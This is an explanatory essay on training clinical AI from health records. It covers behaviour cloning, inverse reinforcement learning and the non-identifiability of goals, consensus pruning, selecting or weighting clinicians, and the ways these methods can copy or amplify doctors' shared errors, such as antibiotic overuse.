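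These plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show that doctors undertreated women. The full method would adjust for the measurements in the record, but a policy trained on men will also make mistakes about men it hasn't seen. Its predictions would suggest unequal treatment only if they fit women worse than they fit those men, and erred in a consistent direction.

A model trained to copy doctors could widen a difference in how they treat men and women. Suppose that doctors give a vasopressor to 60% of men and 40% of women who have the same measurements and the same need. A model given the patient's sex learns these two rates. If it always takes the most likely action, it treats every man and no woman, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. Hiding the patient's sex from the model would give both groups the same probability only if the model couldn't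 infer sex from other measurements, such as height and weight. Even then, the model would learn the average of the two rates, which may be too low for everyone.

Patients who get less treatment sometimes get better care. In New York, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were about two-thirds as likely to get an unneeded antibiotic as patients with private or similar insurance. This comparison is also unadjusted, and the difference may partly reflect age if more of the Medicaid patients were children. But it means a developer can't correct for inequality simply by raising every group's treatment rate to that of the most-treated group.

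### Reasons missing from codes and notes

A doctor can also make a sound decision and document it so poorly that it looks like a mistake. Among the emergency visits that Ladines-Lim and colleagues classed as inappropriate, 46% had no recorded diagnosis for which a doctor might prescribe an antibiotic, even wrongly. The most common codes were for high blood pressure, chest pain and joint pain, yet probably few doctors treat high blood pressure with antibiotics. Ladines-Lim and colleagues suggest that some doctors had a good reason to prescribe and neglected to code it, while others prescribed for something like bronchitis and left out the code to avoid scrutiny.

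A doctor might rightly prescribe an antibiotic to a man with high blood pressure who has an infected cut, but the record might contain a code only for the high blood pressure. A developer who filters out prescriptions that look inappropriate would then remove this one. By the paper's figures, of every 1,000 visits with an antibiotic prescription, 276 would look inappropriate, including 127 with no plausible reason on file. If half of those 127 were sound, the filter would discard about 64 good decisions along with 212 bad ones.

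Billing can produce the opposite error. If a hospital earns more for treating pneumonia than bronchitis, its staff have an incentive to choose the pneumonia code in a borderline case. An antibiotic for that patient will then look appropriate. Ladines-Lim and colleagues warn that quality measures based on diagnosis codes may give doctors who overprescribe a further reason to leave out a revealing code.

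Free-text notes contain more of a doctor's reasoning, but they can be out of date. Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one and editing it. If Monday's note says "suspected pneumonia" and a scan on Tuesday rules it out, those words may still be in Thursday's note because nobody deleted them. A model that takes Thursday's note as part of the patient's state will learn that doctors stop antibiotics in patients with suspected pneumonia, when in fact they stopped because pneumonia had been ruled out. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) found that taking out repeated text helps.

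Doctors don't record some reasons at all. If the doctor didn't write down why the roofer declined a statin, the record looks the same as if the doctor had forgotten the drug.

### Predicting from the doctor's suspicion

Doctors often leave their reasons out of the record, but their orders still reveal much of their thinking. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from such traces. They used data from 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model received each patient's demographics, facts known at admission, and itemised charges from the first day.

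The charges list what staff did but not the results. For a patient with a heart attack, the list might include an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. The model's input doesn't include the troponin level or the patient's blood pressure. But doctors order this combination when they suspect a heart attack, so the model can use the orders as a sign of danger.

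The first day's charges were enough to predict death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89. A published model that used full records, including vital signs, laboratory results and notes, had reached 0.95. For readmission within 30 days the figures were 0.71 and 0.77, and for a stay of a week or more they were 0.82 and 0.86. The model that used charges came this close even though it sometimes had very little data. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm had only half an hour of first-day charges.

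Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". An order can be informative even when its result is reassuring. They cite a finding that patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual times were, on average, less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried about something. A model that relies on the order may still class the patient as high-risk after the doctor has ruled out the suspected illness.

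The comparison is limited because the two models used different patients and hospitals, and because demographic and admission details alone accounted for most of the accuracy. More importantly, although the result shows that a model can predict well from doctors' actions, it doesn't show that a model with full records relies on them. Sick patients have both abnormal measurements and many orders, so a model with access to both could rely on either. To find out which it uses, researchers have to remove the orders or test the model on data from before the doctor acted.

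The University of Michigan did the second kind of test on the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool built into a widely used record system. According to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), the tool did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment. This shows how a tool can appear to detect an illness when it mostly detects that a doctor has begun to look for it. However, this is one product, and other models may rely more on physiology.

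Systems that imitate treatment can take the same shortcut, as the vancomycin example showed. If a model learns to predict antibiotics from the blood cultures that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, it will be least useful for patients whose sepsis the doctor has missed, because they have no culture on file.

### Which errors more data can remove

If doctors' mistakes are random, a model can often average them out. Suppose doctors mean to give a certain kind of patient 500 mL of fluid, but individual doses vary around that target by about 100 mL in either direction. The average of 100 recorded doses will typically be within about 10 mL of 500, and the average of 10,000 doses within about 1 mL. But if all the doctors follow an outdated rule and aim for 700 mL, the average will settle on 700 however many doses the developers collect. In general,

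learned value = appropriate value + shared error + chance error

and only the chance error shrinks as records accumulate, in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

Random errors cause more trouble in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose doctors forget a needed antibiotic for one patient in ten, at random. The fitted probability of prescribing settles at 0.9, so a system that samples its actions will also fail to prescribe for one patient in ten, even with a million records. A system that always takes the most likely action will treat everyone, as long as it has enough examples. With only three similar patients in the records, there is about a 3% chance that doctors forgot the antibiotic for at least two of them and that the system learns to withhold it. With thirty patients, the chance is negligible.

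Many errors in health records are common to large numbers of doctors, because fear of lawsuits, payment for each procedure, default orders and training that predates the current guidelines push them in the same direction. Some are habits particular to one region. Adding records from other regions moves what the model learns toward a wider average, but that average is closer to appropriate care only if the other regions practise better or err in the opposite direction. If the hospitals in a dataset give women too little of a drug, more records from those hospitals will only make the model copy the low dose more precisely.

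## Why behaviour alone does not show which decisions were sound

If most doctors make the same error, a system that copies their actions will make it too. An alternative is to copy the doctors' goals, which inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer by looking for a reward that would make their recorded actions sensible. Developers can then train a system to pursue that reward, perhaps more successfully than the doctors did.

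### Inferring a reward from actions

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that, unlike behaviour cloning, which assumes nothing about why people act, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that they choose actions to maximise an expected reward, given their beliefs about what will follow. This assumption can make IRL useful in situations that the records don't cover. For example, the records contain no prescriptions for a drug that came out last month, but a system with a model of what doctors value could compare the drug's expected effects with those of older drugs. The paper describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

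Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a doctor does. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a widely used way to choose among the possibilities. Developers first pick some features of a trajectory, such as the number of hours a patient spends with low blood pressure. The method then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories that has the same average features as the records and otherwise favours no trajectory over another. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this is the distribution with the most entropy. It has the form

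P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) its features, θ the weight of each feature in the reward, and Z(θ) a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only feature is hours of low blood pressure and its weight is −0.5. A trajectory with two such hours has a reward of −1 and one with five has −2.5, so the first is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely. Training adjusts the weights until the model's average features equal those in the records.

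Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

The formula above applies when each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the probability of each change of state, and assume that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is doubtful in intensive care, where two patients may respond differently to the same drug. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that the method can then steer a policy toward states merely because their outcomes are unpredictable. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by making each choice depend only on what the decision maker knew at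 the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it whenever results are random.

Both versions assume that the demonstrators are near-optimal, meaning that they sometimes choose a worse action but choose better ones more often. This causes trouble when an error is common. In the earlier bronchitis example, doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 70 of 100 visits. For a single choice between two actions, the formula gives

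P(prescribe) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

where r₁ is the reward for prescribing and r₀ the reward for not prescribing. Setting the probability to 0.7 gives r₁ − r₀ = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The method therefore concludes that prescribing is the better action. It can treat a mistake as noise if doctors make it in 10 visits out of 100, but it reads a mistake that they make in 70 as something they want.

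### Two doctors who prescribe alike

Suppose an antibiotic does a typical bronchitis patient slightly more harm than good because of its side effects, with a true effect on health of −0.5. One doctor cares only about health but overestimates the drug, believing its effect is +0.85. A second doctor knows the effect is −0.5 but also values satisfied patients, and assigns a value of 1.35 to the satisfaction of a patient who leaves with a prescription. Both doctors therefore value prescribing at +0.85, since the second doctor's total is −0.5 + 1.35 = 0.85.

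Both doctors prescribe in 70% of visits, so their records look the same, but the two doctors need different remedies. A system that adopted the first doctor's goal and had correct beliefs about the drug would never prescribe it for these patients, while a system that adopted the second doctor's goals would prescribe it in every visit, more often than the doctor did. The second doctor is plausible, since many of the physicians whom Lyu and colleagues surveyed blamed overuse on pressure from patients.

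Looking at more of the doctors' decisions may not be enough for a developer to tell them apart. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics less often to patients who don't ask for them may be trying to keep patients satisfied, but a doctor who cares only about health might do the same, taking a patient's insistence as a sign of worse illness. A doctor who stops prescribing after reading a new trial may have corrected a mistaken belief, or may have stopped because the trial provided an excuse that patients would accept. Health records also rarely mention what patients asked for or what doctors read.

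### Why more records and simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. An explanation of a policy π is any pair for which

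p(R) = π

Each of the two doctors is a planner paired with a reward. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So if we know nothing about how doctors reason, their behaviour is consistent with any goal.

More records would not change this, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person does in every state. This makes the problem worse than other ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which actions are best, so it doesn't matter which version a system learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes another ambiguity, which remains even when the assumed model of behaviour is right. Some changes to a reward,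 such as adding a bonus for reaching a state and an equivalent penalty later, have no effect on behaviour. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments can resolve this second kind of ambiguity, but watching people who make unknown errors cannot.

A scientist faced with many explanations of the same data would normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. Applied to the bronchitis doctors, three of them are:

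- The doctors want nothing and prescribe by a fixed rule.
- The doctors want to do exactly what they do, and succeed perfectly.
- The doctors want to avoid doing what they do, and fail every time.

Each explanation on the list needs only a description of the doctors' behaviour and a few more lines of program. A realistic explanation also has to specify which biases doctors have and how strong each one is, so it is probably longer. The second explanation is especially unhelpful to developers, because a system that pursued the reward it specifies would copy the doctors.

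Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. If an explanation fits the behaviour, so does one that reverses the reward and also reverses how the planner turns that reward into actions. The two explanations are about equally long. The first doctor wants patients to be healthy and wrongly believes that the antibiotic helps. A malicious doctor who wanted patients to be ill, and knew that the drug did more harm than good, would also prescribe it.

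Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are among the simplest for any reasonable programming language, but what counts as reasonable is an open question. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, citing the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour. The paper calls these normative assumptions.

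Some of these assumptions are easy to accept in medicine. Developers of a sepsis system can safely assume that doctors don't want their patients to die. But assuming that doctors mean well doesn't distinguish between the two who prescribe antibiotics, since neither wishes the patient harm. It also doesn't settle how much a patient's satisfaction should count, which determines whether the second doctor is making a mistake.

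Information about how someone reached a decision could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. She calls either way, but her reasoning would show which she wanted. For doctors, the nearest equivalent is any reasoning they record in their notes.

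### Learning or assuming the doctor's bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's reward and way of planning together, by training a neural network to represent the planning. They accept that this is impossible without assumptions and try to make weak ones. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

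They tested both on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids that contained rewards and penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, for example, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. The researchers inferred each demonstrator's reward, planned the best route for it, and measured what share of the maximum true reward the route earned. The average was about 90% when some goals were known and about 86% when the researchers assumed near-optimality instead. The same kind of network earned 80% when they assumed that every demonstrator was noisily rational, and 67% when they assumed that every demonstrator was optimal.

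Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was an imperfect planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% and the network about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, though better networks might reduce it. The method also had to assume that the demonstrator was near-optimal. When they didn't start the network from an optimal planner, the inferred rewards earned only between −4% and 3%.

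These assumptions are hard to apply to bronchitis. Developers might say they know what doctors want during a cardiac arrest, but a doctor who reasons well about cardiac arrest may still overestimate the benefit of antibiotics. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that a person has the same bias across tasks. Assuming that doctors are close to optimal is no better, because the developers are trying to find out whether doctors' prescribing is close to optimal.

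Another approach is to assume a particular bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) points out that a known bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. In its example, reaching either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which they prefer. An optimist, however, takes the risk and heads for the larger one. This works only if the observer knows the person is an optimist. Otherwise, the observer may conclude the person doesn't mind falling.

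A third approach is to ask for more demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people pay attention to some features of a task and neglect others. It directs a demonstrator's attention to the neglected features, collects new demonstrations, and models them separately from the original ones. With doctors, researchers could present the bronchitis cases again after reminding them of the drug's side effects. A doctor who then stopped prescribing had probably overlooked the side effects. This method requires new decisions from doctors, so it cannot be applied to old records alone.

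### Using peers as the standard

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, make a different normative assumption, that a clinician who departs from what most colleagues would do is probably making a mistake. They prefer this standard to patients' outcomes because some clinicians treat sicker patients than others. Their method uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward from everyone's decisions, removes the trajectories that fit that reward worst, and then runs IRL again on the rest.

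The data came from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, and covered 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. Bovenzi and colleagues grouped similar patient measurements into 200 states for each condition. If a measurement was missing, they used the last one taken, or a normal value if there was none. For hypotension, the possible actions were no treatment, vasopressors, a dose of epinephrine, or both. For sepsis, they were no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics, or drugs that act on the blood vessels and heart.

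The first pass gave each state a reward between −1 and 1. For every step in a trajectory, the researchers then calculated the expected reward of the next state under the clinician's action (r_sel) and under the action that was best according to the first pass (r_opt). A trajectory with n steps received the score

C = exp[(1/n) Σ (r_sel − r_opt)]

A clinician who always chose the best action scores 1. A clinician who fell short by 0.1 at one step and 0.3 at another in a four-step trajectory has an average shortfall of 0.1 and scores about 0.90. The researchers ranked the trajectories by this score, removed the lower half, and ran IRL on the rest. They removed whole trajectories because they expected a clinician who made a few visible mistakes to have made others that the first pass missed. They report similar trends when keeping 20% or 80% of trajectories.

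Pruning changed the inferred reward and some of the recommended treatments. In hypotension, the 25 lowest-rated states came to include patients with more severe liver damage. Their average level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre. When the researchers instead removed half the trajectories at random, the average rose by only 18 units per litre. So the score picks out trajectories that affect the result, but this doesn't show that those trajectories contained bad care.

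Bovenzi and colleagues also compared groups of patients. The method removed similar shares of trajectories from most groups, but more from Hispanic patients with sepsis. In hypotension, the estimated gain from following the new policy was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients, 0.0111 larger for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare, and 0.0138 larger for single patients than for married ones. In sepsis, the changes in reward were larger but did not differ significantly between groups. The paper is inconsistent about these results. The introduction places the uneven gains in sepsis, while the results and discussion place them in hypotension. The text also reports a difference by insurance and none by language, but the summary table shows a difference by language and none by insurance.

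Bovenzi and colleagues interpret the larger gain for Black patients as a sign of worse care. That is possible, but the gain measures only how far those patients' treatment was from the consensus. White patients made up 86% of the hypotension group, so the inferred reward mostly reflects how clinicians treated them. If the reward fits Black patients less well, their treatment could appear worse than it was. The differences are also small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

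### What pruning removes

The bronchitis visits show what happens when most clinicians make the same error. Each visit can be modelled as a one-step trajectory whose reward depends directly on the action. Doctors prescribe an antibiotic in 70 visits, so the first pass rates prescribing as better. The 30 visits in which doctors rightly do not prescribe get the lowest scores. Pruning half the visits removes all 30, along with 20 of the others. The 50 that remain all contain the same error, so the second pass finds even stronger support for prescribing.

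Pruning can also remove a justified exception. In the earlier example of unrecorded chest crackles, 30 patients in 100 rightly got an antibiotic. The consensus was not to prescribe, so pruning half the visits removes all 30 prescriptions. A system trained on the rest would never prescribe one to such a patient. This is a danger in the sepsis data, where the state consisted of only five measurements: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed. A doctor who gave an antibiotic because of a blood culture would seem to have given it for no reason.

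The score may also undervalue treatments that work slowly, because it counts only the expected reward of the next state. An antibiotic that takes a day or more to help could score lower than a vasopressor that raises blood pressure within minutes.

The method should work best for errors that are rare and particular to a few clinicians. If doctors forget a needed antibiotic for 10 patients in 100, pruning half the visits removes those 10. However, a cloned policy that always takes its most likely action also corrects such errors, without discarding any data. Because the researchers fix the share to remove in advance, the method discards half the trajectories even if every clinician practised well. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have no clear consensus, and that an inaccurate first pass could lead the method to remove useful data. They suggest making smaller cuts over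 several rounds, which might reduce the loss of useful data. But if most clinicians share an error, each round would still start from a reward that favours it.

They also address the worry that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They argue that the two rewards must differ because the recommended treatments changed after pruning. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the second reward is closer to what patients need. Other methods keep all the demonstrations and give better ones more weight, or base the reward on patients' outcomes. These methods also need some evidence of quality from outside the behaviour.

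The reported gains don't show which decisions were sound, because Bovenzi and colleagues measure them with the reward that their own method inferred. If that reward favoured unnecessary antibiotics, a policy that prescribed more of them would show a gain. Their finding that low-scoring trajectories tended to end in worse states has the same problem, since "worse" also means a lower inferred reward. The paper's only outside check, death in hospital, was not significantly associated with which trajectories the method removed, in either hypotension (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). A patient can receive poor care and survive, so this doesn't prove that the removed decisions were sound. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that length of stay or a return to normal vital signs might be more informative, but leave this to future work.

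## Choosing and weighting whose practice to copy

Developers could copy only the best clinicians, or give the best decisions more weight. Most who try this use patients' outcomes as the outside evidence of quality that consensus pruning lacked.

### All clinicians or the ones with fewer deaths

In 2018, Jason Ku Wang, Jonathan Chen and other Stanford researchers tested whether an order recommender learns more from good doctors than from all doctors. Using hospital records from 2010 to 2013, they compared the number of each clinician's patients who died within 30 days with the number expected for such patients. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually few deaths and 110 had unusually many. Chen told Stanford Medicine that they chose deaths because nobody can game that measure. When they tried other measures, they found much the same doctors at the top and bottom.

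The researchers then assembled three groups of patients with similar recorded characteristics: 1,046 patients of low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 of high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 of all clinicians. From each group, a recommender learned ranked lists of orders for six common admission diagnoses, such as pneumonia and chest pain. They used the AUROC to measure how well each list ranked orders supported by clinical guidelines above other orders.

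The lists learned from all clinicians scored between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the diagnosis. Those learned from low-mortality clinicians scored between 0.79 and 0.84, and the hospital's own order sets scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The ranking was the same when the researchers checked the lists against what clinicians had ordered for patients who did better than expected, with average scores of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78 respectively.

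This doesn't show that low-mortality doctors practise no better than others, because the group for all clinicians had five times as many patients. An uncommon order, needed by one patient in 200, would appear about 5 times among 1,046 patients and 26 times among 5,230, so the larger group gives a much steadier estimate of how often doctors place it. The researchers describe the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Selecting the best clinicians may bring the average closer to good care, but it leaves fewer examples, which makes the average noisier. Training on 1,046 patients drawn from all clinicians would show how much of the gap is due to sample size alone.

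The ranking may also be a weak guide to skill. A clinician with two expected deaths has about a 14% chance of having none, and some of the 1,822 ranked clinicians will land at an extreme by chance. Hospital patients usually see several clinicians, so a death may count against a doctor who had little to do with it. Counting deaths within 30 days also fails to detect most overuse, because an unneeded scan or course of antibiotics rarely kills anyone that soon. A low-mortality doctor may therefore order as many of them as anyone else.

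For a developer with a similar amount of data, the loss of examples from selecting clinicians by mortality probably outweighs the gain in quality. With millions of patients, the reverse could be true, because the lost examples would matter less.

### When to trust the majority

Chen's explanation for the result was that pooling everyone's practice neutralises the unusual behaviour of particular doctors. How well this works depends on how often each doctor is right. Suppose that five doctors judge a yes-or-no decision independently, each is right with probability p, and a system follows the majority. The system is right if at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

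10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five doctors answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. A larger group strengthens both effects, and with 25 doctors the figures are 98% and 15%.

By the same formula, one expert who is right 80% of the time does slightly worse than five ordinary doctors who are each right 70% of the time. But five such experts together would be right 94% of the time, so a developer who could identify them, and had enough of their records, should prefer them.

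Doctors also don't judge independently. Suppose that in half of all cases the five doctors follow the same hospital habit, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they each decide independently. The majority is then right only 77% of the time. Because of shared habits, a thousand records from one hospital may contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

*Chess lessons* (2023), an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, argues for collective judgement by comparing medicine with chess. Unlike the rules of chess, the workings of the body are only partly known, doctors cannot definitively diagnose many syndromes, and experts often disagree. The article concludes that reinforcement learning, which succeeded in chess, may not suit uncertain clinical patterns in health records. It proposes imitating clinicians collectively instead, which doesn't require anyone to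 define a successful outcome.

This is a good reason to doubt that a system can discover better treatments from records alone, but a weaker reason to trust the majority view. If experts disagree because nobody knows the answer, counting their votes won't reveal it, and the majority view may just reflect where most of them trained.

Chen and colleagues asked, when they described OrderRex, whether common practice is "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". They suggested that whether a recommendation is correct may matter less than whether it improves on the present situation, in which each doctor relies mostly on personal experience. That comparison is fair for a doctor who rarely sees a condition and would otherwise guess, but it is less reassuring for bronchitis, where a doctor who rightly withholds antibiotics would learn from the system that most colleagues prescribe them.

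### How quickly records go out of date

Adding more clinicians' records helps only if those clinicians practised the way the system should. In 2017, Chen's group found that one month of recent records predicted doctors' orders better than twelve months of older ones. They estimated that a record's value for prediction halves about every four months. By this estimate, a record from a year ago is worth an eighth of a new one, and a record from three years ago about one five-hundredth, so twelve months of three-year-old records would add less than one day of recent ones.

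The effect on accuracy is smaller than these fractions suggest. In a related test, the group predicted admission orders for patients in 2013, with an AUROC of 0.92 after training on records from 2012 and 0.89 after training on records from 2009. Doctors ordered 37% of the top ten suggestions based on the 2012 records, compared with 30% for the 2009 records. Much of hospital care presumably stays the same from year to year, so even old records can predict routine orders. Training on all the records from 2009 to 2012 did no better than training on those from 2012 alone.

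Favouring recent records helps a system predict what doctors will do next, but it doesn't always help patients. It improves the system's decisions when practice has improved, as when unneeded antibiotic prescribing fell between 2019 and 2023. But if doctors take up a new scan that helps few people, favouring recent records teaches the system to order that scan sooner.

Using only recent records also makes it harder to be selective about clinicians, because both filters remove patients. A developer who keeps only the past few months of records, and then only the fifth of clinicians with the fewest patient deaths, may have too little data left for a model to learn anything but the most common orders.

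### Copying the doctor who suits the patient

A doctor who is average overall may still be the best for a particular kind of patient. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find and copy that doctor. They regard doctors' actions as the main store of medical knowledge, because doctors learn most of what they know through practice and write down very little of it.

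Their method begins by estimating which doctor gets the best results with each kind of patient. Let X be everything on record about a patient before a doctor takes over, J the doctor, and Y the patient's later outcome, with higher numbers for better results. The best doctor for a patient with history x is

j*(x) = arg max over j of E[Y | J = j, X = x]

Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict a doctor's next action from the patient's history. It trains first on all doctors' records, which are plentiful enough to teach it common practice, and then on one doctor's records, which only have to teach it how that doctor differs. For a new patient, the system chooses the doctor whose care has the best expected outcome and recommends the action that doctor's model predicts. It might copy one emergency doctor for an 80-year-old with chest pain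 and another for a 30-year-old with the same complaint.

The formula gives a doctor's real effect only if, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of doctor is as good as random. This is more believable than assuming the same about treatments, because patients in an emergency department often get whichever doctor is free, while doctors choose treatments based on how ill a patient looks (confounding by indication). The assumption fails if senior doctors take the patients who look worst and nobody records how they looked. The most skilled doctors would then seem to have the worst results. Knecht and colleagues also consider the simple case where one doctor is responsible from assignment until the outcome, which fits an emergency visit better than a long hospital stay.

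The method also needs enough similar patients for every doctor. If 100 equally good doctors each treat 100 patients of the same kind, and 10% of patients do badly on average, the luckiest doctor will typically have only about 3 bad outcomes and will look more than three times as good as the rest. A system that picks the doctor with the best results would copy this one because of luck alone. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the best of many doctors is difficult, and they use specialised statistical estimators to do it.

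Even a doctor who really does get better results may be hard to copy usefully. The results may come from listening carefully or explaining a treatment well, which the orders don't record. The model also learns any unhelpful habits the doctor has. The paper's preliminary results show how well a model trained on emergency department records from the University of California, San Francisco predicts clinicians' actions. They don't show whether patients would do better if their doctors followed the policy.

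### Giving better cases more weight

Selecting doctors treats all of a doctor's cases alike. Developers can instead weight the cases, by multiplying each recorded decision's share of the training objective by a number w:

(1/N) Σ w_i · log π(a_i | s_i)

In the earlier bronchitis example, where 70 of 100 visits ended in an antibiotic, suppose prescriptions have the weight w₁ and decisions not to prescribe have the weight w₀. The fitted probability of prescribing is then

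p = 70w₁ / (70w₁ + 30w₀)

If decisions to prescribe an antibiotic for bronchitis get a weight of 0.5 and decisions not to prescribe get a weight of 1, the system's probability of prescribing falls from 0.70 to 0.54, so a system that takes the most likely action still prescribes every time. Not prescribing, the right decision, becomes more likely only when its weight is more than 7/3 times the weight for prescribing. If the weights depend on whether the patient recovered, they will be about equal, since nearly everyone with bronchitis recovers with or without an antibiotic, and the probability of prescribing will stay near 0.7. Weighting by outcome can therefore correct only errors that affect the outcome being measured.

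*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) reviews several ways of learning from cases of mixed quality. Some methods weight each case by how much confidence the developers have in it, some filter out poor cases, and others estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. T-REX starts from a ranking of whole demonstrations and learns a reward that scores the better ones higher. DemoDICE learns from imperfect demonstrations without new interaction, which suits hospital records.

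Islam's own first method, HALIDE, gives each trajectory a quality score z and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

The constant α sets how much the weights differ. With α = 1, an average trajectory (z = 0) has a weight of 0.5, one that is a standard deviation better has 0.73, and one that is a standard deviation worse has 0.27. The system therefore still learns from poor trajectories, but less than from good ones.

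HALIDE builds on an earlier method called THEMES, which allows for changes in a clinician's priorities as a patient gets better or worse. THEMES splits each trajectory into stretches, groups stretches in which clinicians seem to follow the same policy, and learns a separate policy for each group. HALIDE adds the weights when learning these policies but not when grouping the stretches, so that a poor decision can still help show what the clinician was trying to do.

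Islam first tested HALIDE on 244 students who used a tutoring program and chose, for most problems, whether to solve them alone, work with the tutor or study a worked example. HALIDE based its weights on how much the students' test scores improved. When THEMES learned only from the most successful students, it predicted later students' choices with an AUROC of 0.803. Adding the other students with equal weights gave 0.769, and adding them with HALIDE's weights gave 0.827.

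The hospital tests used records of patients at risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during sepsis. The records came from Christiana Care in Delaware, the Mayo Clinic and MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston intensive care database. The table gives the AUROC for predicting clinicians' actions, with and without weights. The "expert" cases are those Islam selected as good demonstrations.

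| Records | Expert cases, equal weights | Expert cases, weighted | All cases, equal weights | All cases, weighted (HALIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.632 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.858 | 0.874 |

When the system learned from all cases, weighting them raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 in each hospital dataset. But at Christiana Care, the system did better when it learned from the expert cases alone. Weighting all cases there lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.654 to 0.627. With only the expert cases, weighting made no difference on MIMIC-III and slightly reduced the AUROC at Mayo. HALIDE's score on MIMIC-III had a standard deviation of 0.11, several times its gain over equal weights, so even its best result may be partly due to chance.

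Weighting sometimes substantially lowered the F1 score of a simpler method that learns one policy for the whole stay. When this method was trained on all the Christiana Care cases, it scored 0.637 with equal weights and 0.527 with unequal ones. The weights caused the drop, because adding the worse cases with equal weights had slightly raised the score, from 0.623 to 0.637. Islam instead cites the 0.527 as a sign that adding worse cases introduces noise.

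### Weighting individual decisions

HALIDE gives every decision in a hospital stay the same weight, even if a doctor made nine sensible decisions and one bad one. Islam's second method, CCHAL, tries to work out which decisions mattered. It starts with a rank for each trajectory, based on a model that predicts septic shock, and treats that rank as the average credit due to the trajectory's decisions. It also assumes that similar decisions for similar patients deserve similar credit. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a smooth function from limited data, then finds credits that fit all the trajectories at once.

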